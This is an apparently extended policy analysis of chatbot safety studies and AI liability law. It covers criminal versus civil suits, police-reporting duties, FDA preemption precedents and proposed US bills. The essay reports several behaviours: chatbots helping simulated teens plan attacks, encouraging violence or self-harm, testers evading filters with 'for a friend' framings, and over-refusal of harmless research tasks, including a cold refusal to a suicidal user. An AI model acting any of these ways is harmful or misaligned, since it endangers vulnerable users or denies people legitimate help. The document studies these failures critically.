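Recent tests suggest that chatbots have plenty of room to improve. In November and December 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations, and planted clues to the user's intent.

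Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. Gizmodo considered the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, and some of the help, such as a map of a school, would be harmless if given to someone else. But the gap between Claude and Perplexity is very wide, so some companies could clearly do better with existing technology.

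Newer models aren't always safer. Kaun (2026), presenting CCDH's research, reports that 43% of an older ChatGPT model's responses to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs were harmful, compared with 53% for its successor, GPT-5.

Results also depend on how people reach the model. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to five models. They asked each question 100 times through the developers' own apps and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that other businesses use to build products, for a total of 30,000 responses. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% through the API. For some questions, advice to call a crisis line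 counted as a direct answer, so a direct answer isn't always harmful. Still, a small company that builds a chatbot on another company's model may get a less cautious version than the one in the developer's own app.

Chatbots that behave similarly at the start of a conversation can behave very differently as it continues. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused suggestions to seek help up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, but the average number of refusals before a chatbot stopped recommending it ranged from 0.01 to 9.94. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

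The chatbot that most persistently repeated its referral rarely asked whether the user was safe after the conversation moved on, while the Claude models asked in nearly every reply to a refusal but seldom repeated the referral. A legislature could require the first referral, as California does for companion chatbots, and every chatbot here would comply. It would struggle to define a crime covering what a chatbot does after that, because nobody knows which behaviour is best.

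*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) also simulated people in crisis, including a teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked about suicidal intent in their first response, but their rates of "high-intensity" harm were still 8–12% and 10–23%, respectively.

Chatbots can behave worse in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases, though another passage of the paper gives 17%. These rates are a poor guide to what happens with ordinary users, because the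 researchers looked for people who had come to harm. Most of the chats were also with GPT-4o, an old model.

### Random failures and hidden purposes

Opponents of output crimes point out that a model can answer the same question differently each time, as Jacobs notes in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A developer therefore can't guarantee what its chatbot will say next. This is a good reason not to make a single bad answer a crime, but a poor excuse for a company that knows its chatbot often fails in a particular way and does nothing. Similarly, a brewery can't guarantee every bottle, but it can stop selling a batch after customers fall ill.

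Users can also hide their intentions. Kaun says CCDH's testers easily got past ChatGPT's filters by claiming a request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". Prosecuting a company that had been convincingly lied to would be unfair and wouldn't deter much, because the company would have had no reason to act differently.

But many users hide nothing. One person in Moore and colleagues' study told a chatbot they wanted to kill employees of an AI company, and the chatbot's reply endorsed retribution. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message that looks harmless alone can be concerning as part of a longer pattern. So a company can't fairly claim that a user deceived it just because the last question sounded innocent.

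### The incentive to refuse

A criminal law would punish a company if its model helped a murderer, but not if the model refused to help a crime novelist. The easiest way to reduce the risk of prosecution is to have the model refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request, including many lawful requests, a practice researchers call over-refusal.

Models now refuse harmless everyday questions less often. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic tests as "close to saturated" for six models, meaning they now refuse few of the tests' harmless questions. But companies developed those models under fairly weak liability, and specialists still have trouble getting harmless questions answered.

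In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 research tasks in protein design. The tasks came in matched sets of three that differed mainly in the protein involved, from a harmless human one to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

To test whether models refused the right tasks, the researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless tasks from its rate on the riskiest ones. A model that refused everything or nothing would score zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six other models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the riskiest tasks. A prosecutor, or a company trying to avoid prosecution, could easily mistake indiscriminate refusals for safety.

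Refusing can itself be dangerous. Cantor and colleagues collected one response in which a chatbot told someone who reported suicidal thoughts that it couldn't help with requests related to self-harm, and offered a link. A company's lawyers might like that answer, but it is a cold way to respond to someone in danger.

Criminal liability for outputs would cause fewer refusals of harmless requests if it applied only after a company had ignored a specific warning. Answering an ordinary question about poisons or guns would then carry little legal risk.

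### Small companies and open weights

OpenAI can afford reviewers and criminal defence lawyers, but a two-person firm that offers a homework chatbot can't. The GUARD Act would make the firm that offers the chatbot liable, even though the chatbot may run on the less cautious API version of the model. Some small firms would probably leave the market, which isn't always a loss. Character.AI ended open-ended role-play for under-18s after families sued, which is roughly what its critics wanted.

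Open-weight developers have a harder problem because they can't see conversations on other people's computers or close anyone's account. If any harmful output were a crime, their only safe option would be not to publish their models. If the crime were ignoring warnings, most of them wouldn't be liable, but the law would also do little to protect people who use their models. An output crime probably can't protect those users without discouraging developers from publishing open-weight models.

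### The penalty for knowing

Suppose two companies sell equally flawed chatbots. One simulates 10,000 conversations with users who reveal violent plans, finds that its chatbot helps with those plans in 3% of them, and releases it while working on a fix. The other runs no tests. If the crime requires knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors have a much better case against the company that ran the tests. Its lawyers might advise it to test less, or at least to keep fewer records.

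The most serious objection is that criminal liability would discourage companies from sharing evidence of harm. This matters because a model's developer is usually the only one who can study it properly. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Few companies would agree if each report could become evidence at a criminal trial.

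Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but that rule wouldn't apply to a company that never suspected a particular fault. Making negligence a crime would remove the advantage of not looking for faults, but it would also put people at risk of prison for carelessness. It would be better to protect companies that test. Several states already shield companies' environmental audits from use in court, or reduce penalties for companies that report and fix what they find. An AI law could similarly stop prosecutors from using a company's own test results against it if the company acted on them within a set time.

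Legislators could also base the crime on warnings from outside, such as a call from the police or a victim's complaint, which a company can't avoid by testing less.

### What would a duty to report users involve?

Uthmeier wants AI companies to tell the police about users who plan violence, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). This is difficult because such people are very rare and chatbots have a huge number of users.

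OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a million is planning violence, that makes 1,200 people. An automatic detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would still flag about 1.2 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real planner. If human reviewers then checked every flagged account, missed no real planner, and correctly cleared 99% of the innocent ones, about 12,000 innocent people would still be flagged, or 10 for every real planner.

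| | Planning violence | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,200 | About 1.2 million |
| Still suspected after review | 1,200 | About 12,000 |

At ten minutes per account, the review would take 200,000 hours a week, the work of about 5,000 full-time staff. Even then, ten of every eleven people reported to the police would be innocent. The detector's error rate would have to be about one in a million, a thousand times lower than in this example, for half of the accounts it flags to belong to real planners.

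The figures are invented, and the real detector may be much better. In Moore and colleagues' study, a language model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and human reviewers agreed with 82 of those flags. The people in the study were in crisis, so violent thoughts were much more common than among ordinary users. That helps explain why a far larger share of the flags was correct than in the invented example. The 51 false alarms were only about 0.013% of all messages, but someone who sends a hundred messages a week could be wrongly flagged on any of them.

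Twelve thousand mistaken reports a week, even spread across many countries, would make it hard for police to find the useful ones. By comparison, OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 309 requests from governments in the second half of 2025, ten of them emergencies. Some people would get a frightening police visit because of a short story. Others would stop confiding in a chatbot, although Moore and colleagues note that talking about thoughts of suicide or violence can help.

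A duty to search every conversation and report anything suspicious looks like a bad idea, and courts have been wary of duties that require pervasive monitoring, according to Mondaq. A duty to report what a human reviewer has already found is more reasonable. Federal law takes this approach to images of child abuse, which online services must report if they know about them but don't have to look for. Violent intent is much harder to recognise than an illegal image, though, so the law would need to specify how sure the reviewer must be of that intent.

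OpenAI already does something like this voluntarily. Automatic systems flag conversations, trained staff review them, and the company says it notifies the police when the risk to others is "imminent and credible". According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's 2025 policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Writing this threshold into law might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had judged that the suspect's messages didn't meet it. A lower threshold might have led OpenAI to report the suspect, but also many people who would never have hurt anyone. In April 2026 OpenAI said its criteria were flexible because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, method or time.

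### Civil suits as a milder tool

Most people who blame a chatbot for a death have sued. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the family of Tiru Chabba sued over the Florida State University shooting. In December 2025, the family of Suzanne Adams alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to her murder by her son. By spring 2026, no such case had produced a judgment against an AI company, according to The Straits Times, though some had settled.

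Civil suits work better than prosecutions for unpredictable products. A jury can decide that a company's safeguards were unreasonable without finding that anyone had a guilty mind, and the damages go to the victim's family. Companies can also insure against civil damages, and an insurer has reason to charge a careless company more.

Civil lawsuits may already be having some effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025, soon after the Raine family sued. The company was also facing a lot of bad publicity, so the suit may not have been the main reason.

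Two proposals in the Senate would make these suits easier to win:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Josh Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. Developers would be liable when a failure to take reasonable care caused harm, including emotional distress, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*.
- A draft of nearly 300 pages from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would go further. Developers would also face strict liability, and a deployer that substantially modified a model would count as its developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) says the draft also contains chatbot crimes with fines of up to $100,000 per offence.

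Treating AI as a product would settle an argument OpenAI is making in the Florida suits. The mention of emotional distress is riskier, because chatbots have upsetting conversations with millions of people, and a company that could be sued over any of them would have good reason to avoid the subject of suicide altogether.

Civil liability has weaker versions of the same problems as criminal liability. Plaintiffs can use a company's test results against it, and they seldom sue over a refusal. But a mistaken civil verdict costs a company money, while a mistaken criminal verdict can leave someone with a criminal conviction or even, if the law allows it, a prison sentence. Civil suits are therefore the better tool for ordinary carelessness.

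### A crime of ignoring warnings

The most defensible output crime would cover companies that recklessly ignore a specific warning. Prosecutors would have to prove that:

- somebody with authority at the company received a specific warning, either about a particular user or about a dangerous failure that others could reproduce;
- that person understood that there was a serious risk of death or injury;
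- the company didn't take reasonable steps in the time it had;
- the chatbot then encouraged or helped that user, or failed in the way the warning described.

The company would be liable, but a manager would be liable only if they had seen the warning and chosen to do nothing. Imprisoning that manager would be easier to justify than imprisoning a chief executive who never heard about the warning.

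The San Francisco stalking suit, in which OpenAI allegedly had two warnings about the same man, shows the kind of case that might qualify. If ChatGPT then helped him and somebody was seriously hurt, a jury could reasonably ask why the account was still open. The Florida State University shooting wouldn't qualify if OpenAI is right that it identified the gunman's account only afterwards. Tumbler Ridge would be borderline. OpenAI closed the account, so the argument would be about whether it should also have called the police or stopped the user from opening another.

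Such cases would be rare, so criminal liability probably wouldn't make models much safer. It would mainly affect the people who read complaints and decide whether to close an account, who currently have little to fear from leaving a dangerous one open.

Companies would need protection from false warnings. An angry former partner could report an innocent person, and campaigners could send thousands of vague complaints and then claim that the company had ignored them. The law could require each large chatbot company to staff an address for urgent warnings, and count a warning only if it identified the account or included the conversation. A company that investigated promptly and reached a reasonable conclusion would have a defence, even if the conclusion proved wrong.

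## Does approval replace liability, or do they need each other?

Lawsuits and prosecutions usually follow an injury, while an approval agency tries to prevent one. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, worked out when each does better in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He had civil suits in mind. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would take every precaution worth its cost, and no official would need to tell it what to do. Whether companies really expect that depends on four questions:

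- Does the company know more about the risk than the government does?
- Could it pay for the harm?
- Would anybody sue it?
- How much does each system cost to run?

The answers are quite different for a chatbot that encourages one user's crime and for a model that helps somebody release an engineered virus.

### Bad advice and engineered viruses

A developer usually knows far more than an agency about how its chatbot talks to people. The developer has the conversations, the complaints and its own test results, and it can change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. An agency that wrote rules for every dangerous conversation would get many of them wrong. Liability makes sense here because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. When the danger is a virus, the government may know as much as the developer or more, because its scientists understand pathogens and it has intelligence about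 who wants to use them.

A large AI company can afford to compensate one victim's family. A two-person firm with a homework helper may not be able to, but it can buy insurance. No company could pay for a pandemic. Much of an AI company's value is profit that investors expect in future, and that value would collapse if its model helped kill thousands of people, just when the victims needed the money.

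Families who find a chatbot's messages on a dead relative's phone often sue, and the messages are good evidence. Someone attacked by a stranger might never learn that the stranger had consulted a chatbot. After a mass-casualty attack, survivors would certainly look for somebody to sue, but an attacker who ran an open-weight model on his own computer might leave no record of which one he used.

Courts hear only the cases people bring, while an agency has to review safe products as well as dangerous ones. Reviewing every chatbot before release would be expensive and would rarely prevent a crime. Checking frontier models for a few severe dangers would cost much less, because few companies train them. Twenty reviews a year at $10 million each would pay for themselves if they lowered the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points.

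So liability suits the chatbot case fairly well, but the virus case needs regulation. Liability is no use against human extinction, the worst outcome some AI researchers fear, because nobody would be left to file a lawsuit.

### What a $10 billion company will spend

Suppose a precaution would remove a 1% chance that a model causes $100 billion in harm. On average it prevents $1 billion in harm, so it is worth up to $1 billion to society. But a company with $10 billion in assets can't lose more than $10 billion, however large the verdict. If lawsuits are the only pressure on it, it will spend at most 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. In general:

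most the company will spend = p × q × min(H, A)

Here p is the reduction in the chance of disaster, q is the chance that victims sue and win, H is the harm, and A is the company's assets. The $100 million figure holds only if q is 100%. If victims would sue and win only half the time, it falls to $50 million.

If the precaution costs $300 million, the company will skip it, even though society would have a net gain of $700 million. An agency could refuse to approve the model without it. But the agency might have the numbers wrong. If the precaution removes only a 0.1% chance of disaster, it is worth $100 million, and requiring it wastes $200 million. The company's engineers might know this, but they would have a reason to say so even if it were false.

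Shavell built a formal model around these two weaknesses in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). Regulators lack perfect information, and companies that might escape a suit or couldn't pay damages take too little care. Using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. A minimum standard binds the companies that lawsuits don't deter, and liability gives unusually dangerous companies a reason to do more than the minimum. The minimum can then be lower than if regulation were used alone. An AI agency could therefore review fewer dangers, and finish sooner, if victims kept the right to sue over the rest.

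Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between $100 million and $1 billion, but no insurer is likely to sell a $100 billion policy. Nuclear power is a rough guide to how far insurance can go. The government licenses each reactor, and operators must carry private insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that level. A shared fund mainly helps victims rather than deterring carelessness, because other companies pay most of the bill. But those companies would have good reason to complain about a careless rival.

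### When FDA approval protects a manufacturer

A developer that had spent months satisfying an agency would object if a jury could still punish it for releasing the model. American courts have accepted that objection for some medical products and rejected it for others.

In 1996 a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's blocked artery when the balloon catheter, inflated beyond the pressure stated on its label, burst. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, and the 1976 device law bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the duties a jury enforces in a damages suit are state requirements, so the suit over the catheter's design and label failed. Patients can still sue a device maker that broke the FDA's rules.

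Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her right forearm to gangrene after an injection of the nausea drug Phenergan entered an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger but didn't rule out the riskier method of injection. Congress has never written a clause for prescription drugs like the one for medical devices, and FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning first and get approval afterwards. The company could therefore have obeyed both the FDA and Vermont law, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld her award six to three.

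In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to four to throw out a New Hampshire jury's $21 million award to Karen Bartlett. She had taken Mutual's generic painkiller for a sore shoulder, and a rare reaction destroyed most of her skin and left her nearly blind. Federal law requires a generic to have the same active ingredient and label as the brand-name drug, so Mutual couldn't lawfully have made it safer. Mutual could have stopped selling the drug, but the majority did not accept that as a way to obey both federal and state law.

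These results follow from the wording of the statutes and from what each company was free to change. They make less sense as safety policy, because a patient's right to sue over a bad warning can depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name pill or the generic.

How closely the FDA reviewed the product also matters. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a woman sue over a pacemaker because the FDA had only put it through clearance, a lighter review in which the agency mainly checked that it resembled an older device. The Court noted that the agency spent about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a clearance. A company has a much better claim to protection in court after the longer review.

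### Should approval protect an AI developer?

If Congress created an approval agency without addressing lawsuits, courts would probably follow *Wyeth*, provided developers could improve their safeguards without prior approval. If every change needed approval, a developer could argue, as Mutual did, that the law had stopped it from fixing the fault. The simplest remedy is to let developers tighten safeguards at once and tell the agency afterwards. A deployer that builds on another company's model is somewhat like a generic manufacturer, because it can't retrain the model. But it would have a weaker defense, because it can write its own instructions and filters.

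The argument for making approval a full defence is that juries see the person a product hurt but not the people it helped. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in *Riegel*. An agency can weigh both groups, and its decision applies nationwide, whereas juries in different states may impose conflicting requirements. A full defence would also give developers a reason to cooperate with reviewers.

Making approval a full defence to liability still looks like a mistake for AI. Current tests can't rule out rare failures, and an approval in March is little evidence of how a company handled a warning in September. The *Wyeth* majority observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits can expose hazards it doesn't know about. An AI agency would have the same problem with products that change much faster. Michigan adopted something close to a full defence for FDA-approved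 drugs in the 1990s and repealed it in 2023.

A narrower defence is easier to support. Suppose the agency considered whether a model should answer questions about viruses, saw all the company's results, and required a particular filter. A jury shouldn't punish the company for using that filter. The company should lose this protection if it hid test results, and it should have none for dangers the agency never examined, such as the model encouraging suicide. On everything else, courts could treat approval as they ordinarily treat obeying a safety rule in the US, as evidence of care that doesn't settle the case.

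Approval should count for more in a criminal trial. Courts already recognise a defence for people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was lawful. But approval to release a model doesn't cover ignoring a later report that the model is helping somebody plan a murder.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

Under the FRONTIER Act, no official would have to find a model safe before release, so the bill can't offer the kind of approval that protected Medtronic. Its immunity clause protects the licensed verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue them only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Victims would lose fairly little money because of this immunity, since a small auditing firm could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But the immunity removes one reason for verifiers to be careful,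 which makes the threat of losing their licence more important.

The verifiers' work would also help people who sue developers. The biggest developers would have to publish each assessment, with some redactions, and keep the full version for at least five years. If an assessment recommended a fix and the developer ignored it, that would be strong evidence of carelessness.

The bigger dispute is over preemption of state law. The U.S. House text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate how deployers and users employ AI, and enforce general laws that don't target AI developers.

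Ordinary negligence suits and homicide charges should survive, because those laws apply to everybody, but the bill could be clearer about this. The earlier June discussion draft expressly preserved state common-law remedies, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, while the July bill's preemption section doesn't mention them. After *Riegel*, a developer could argue that a verdict against it for skipping an outside audit imposes an obligation in an area where the bill bars states from imposing one. The exception for general laws ought to defeat that argument, but a sentence preserving damages suits would prevent years of litigation.

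Florida's proposed criminal offense for AI companies would probably survive too, since it isn't about disclosure, audits or reporting. The requirement James Uthmeier wants, that companies report dangerous users to the police, is more vulnerable. The bill's third area covers reports to any government body about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and OpenAI would surely argue that this includes a user's threats.

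The clause also leaves a gap because it protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A state could not order an outside audit of a smaller model for catastrophic risks, and the bill wouldn't require one either.

Utah's failed HB 286 shows what states could lose under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, for chatbots that minors use, publish a child protection plan. The act would still let states require the child protection plan, but it would block the duties that Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes as the core of the bill.

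### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft of the AEGIS Act, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Leaked AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Displaced | Displaced |
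| State child-safety laws | Kept | Kept |
| Ordinary negligence suits | Probably kept | Kept, according to Anthropic |
| State court orders halting a model over catastrophic risk | Not barred | Barred |
| Who checks the largest developers | Verifiers with a government licence | Evaluators that certify themselves |

The fourth row matters because states are already asking for such orders. Florida has requested one against OpenAI, and the eight states that sued the company in October want to halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for any court to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would not defer to its view and would have to consider the harm to the developer.

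Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and that the draft preserves state common law on liability. He pointed out that Congress also overrides the states on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices.

Those two precedents lead to opposite results for victims. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages over plutonium contamination, even though states may not regulate nuclear safety. Under *Riegel*, most people injured by an approved high-risk device can't sue over its design. If Anthropic means what Cimino says about liability, its draft should explicitly adopt the nuclear model.

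Both precedents also involve a demanding federal review. Anthropic's draft bill would displace state rules in exchange for review by evaluators whom developers can pay directly, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That review is much closer to the 20-hour clearance than to the 1,200-hour approval. The draft also seems to fall short of Anthropic's own position in June, when it opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework it was proposing (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier-AI law, called the draft weaker than that framework.

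The draft's caution about federal power is defensible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI preferred the FRONTIER Act, but he thought it might make sense to limit rulemaking and shutdown powers if one expected a hostile president to abuse them. Anthropic has had that experience, which explains why a company would want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, but not why state judges should lose the power to act. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

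### A floor or a ceiling?

Technology companies want one national rule. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complained that some state laws make companies verify users' ages while others restrict the data they need to do it. He said inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His group estimates that preempting state laws would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

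The conflict over age checks is real, but it concerns consumer rules, many of which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. The case for uniform rules is stronger for frontier models, because a developer can't sensibly train one version for Utah and another for Vermont. It is weaker for audits and reports, since a company can usually satisfy several states by meeting the strictest standard.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle fraud and children's safety. Shavell's tests suggest a similar division. Fiefia objects to freezing state law for three years, as the June draft proposed, because AI changes too quickly. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC would have Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

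Lori Trahan plans to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that federal law sets a minimum standard and states can go further, which is closer to Butler's position. Ted Lieu also opposes a federal limit on how strict state laws can be, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

A federal floor is the better choice while nobody knows which precautions work, but courts would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Utah's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, but if Utah also covered incidents too small for the federal definition, its law would be stronger in that respect. Trahan could avoid much of this difficulty by having courts compare laws duty by duty.

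### Which tool for which harm?

Approval makes the most sense for a few abilities that could cause a disaster no company could pay for, such as helping to build biological weapons. Civil liability is better for the harm a chatbot does to an individual user or victim. A product that has a stated purpose and could do serious harm if it fails, such as a chatbot that advises people with chest pain, needs both.

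Senators have discussed using both approval and liability to address catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were considering a duty of care for frontier developers and a government power to block unsafe models. The plan would also override state AI laws. No text was public, so it was unclear whether victims could sue a developer that breached its duty. If only the government could enforce the duty, overriding state law might leave victims worse off.

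Criminal law helps an approval agency mainly by punishing lies. Reviewers depend on what the company tells them, so a company that hides a bad result on a virus test can get a dangerous model approved. Executives who conceal such results, or release a model the agency has refused, should face prison. Criminal law also supplements liability when money can't deter. The company in the worked example ignores $90 billion of the possible harm because it can't pay for it, but its chief executive can still go to prison. Shavell's 1985 paper, *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, makes a similar argument.

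AI agents that hack computers fall between the chatbot and the virus because the damage they can do varies so much in size. A business that loses $50,000 can sue, but if an agent disables hospitals across the country, perhaps no developer could pay for the damage. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to use reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

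That bill would work much better alongside an approval agency. The agency's tests would establish what the developer knew about the agent's abilities, and its rules would help a jury judge which safeguards were reasonable. "Reason to know" is a fair test for having to compensate a hospital for its losses, but prosecutors seeking a prison sentence should have to prove that the executive actually knew of the danger and disregarded it.
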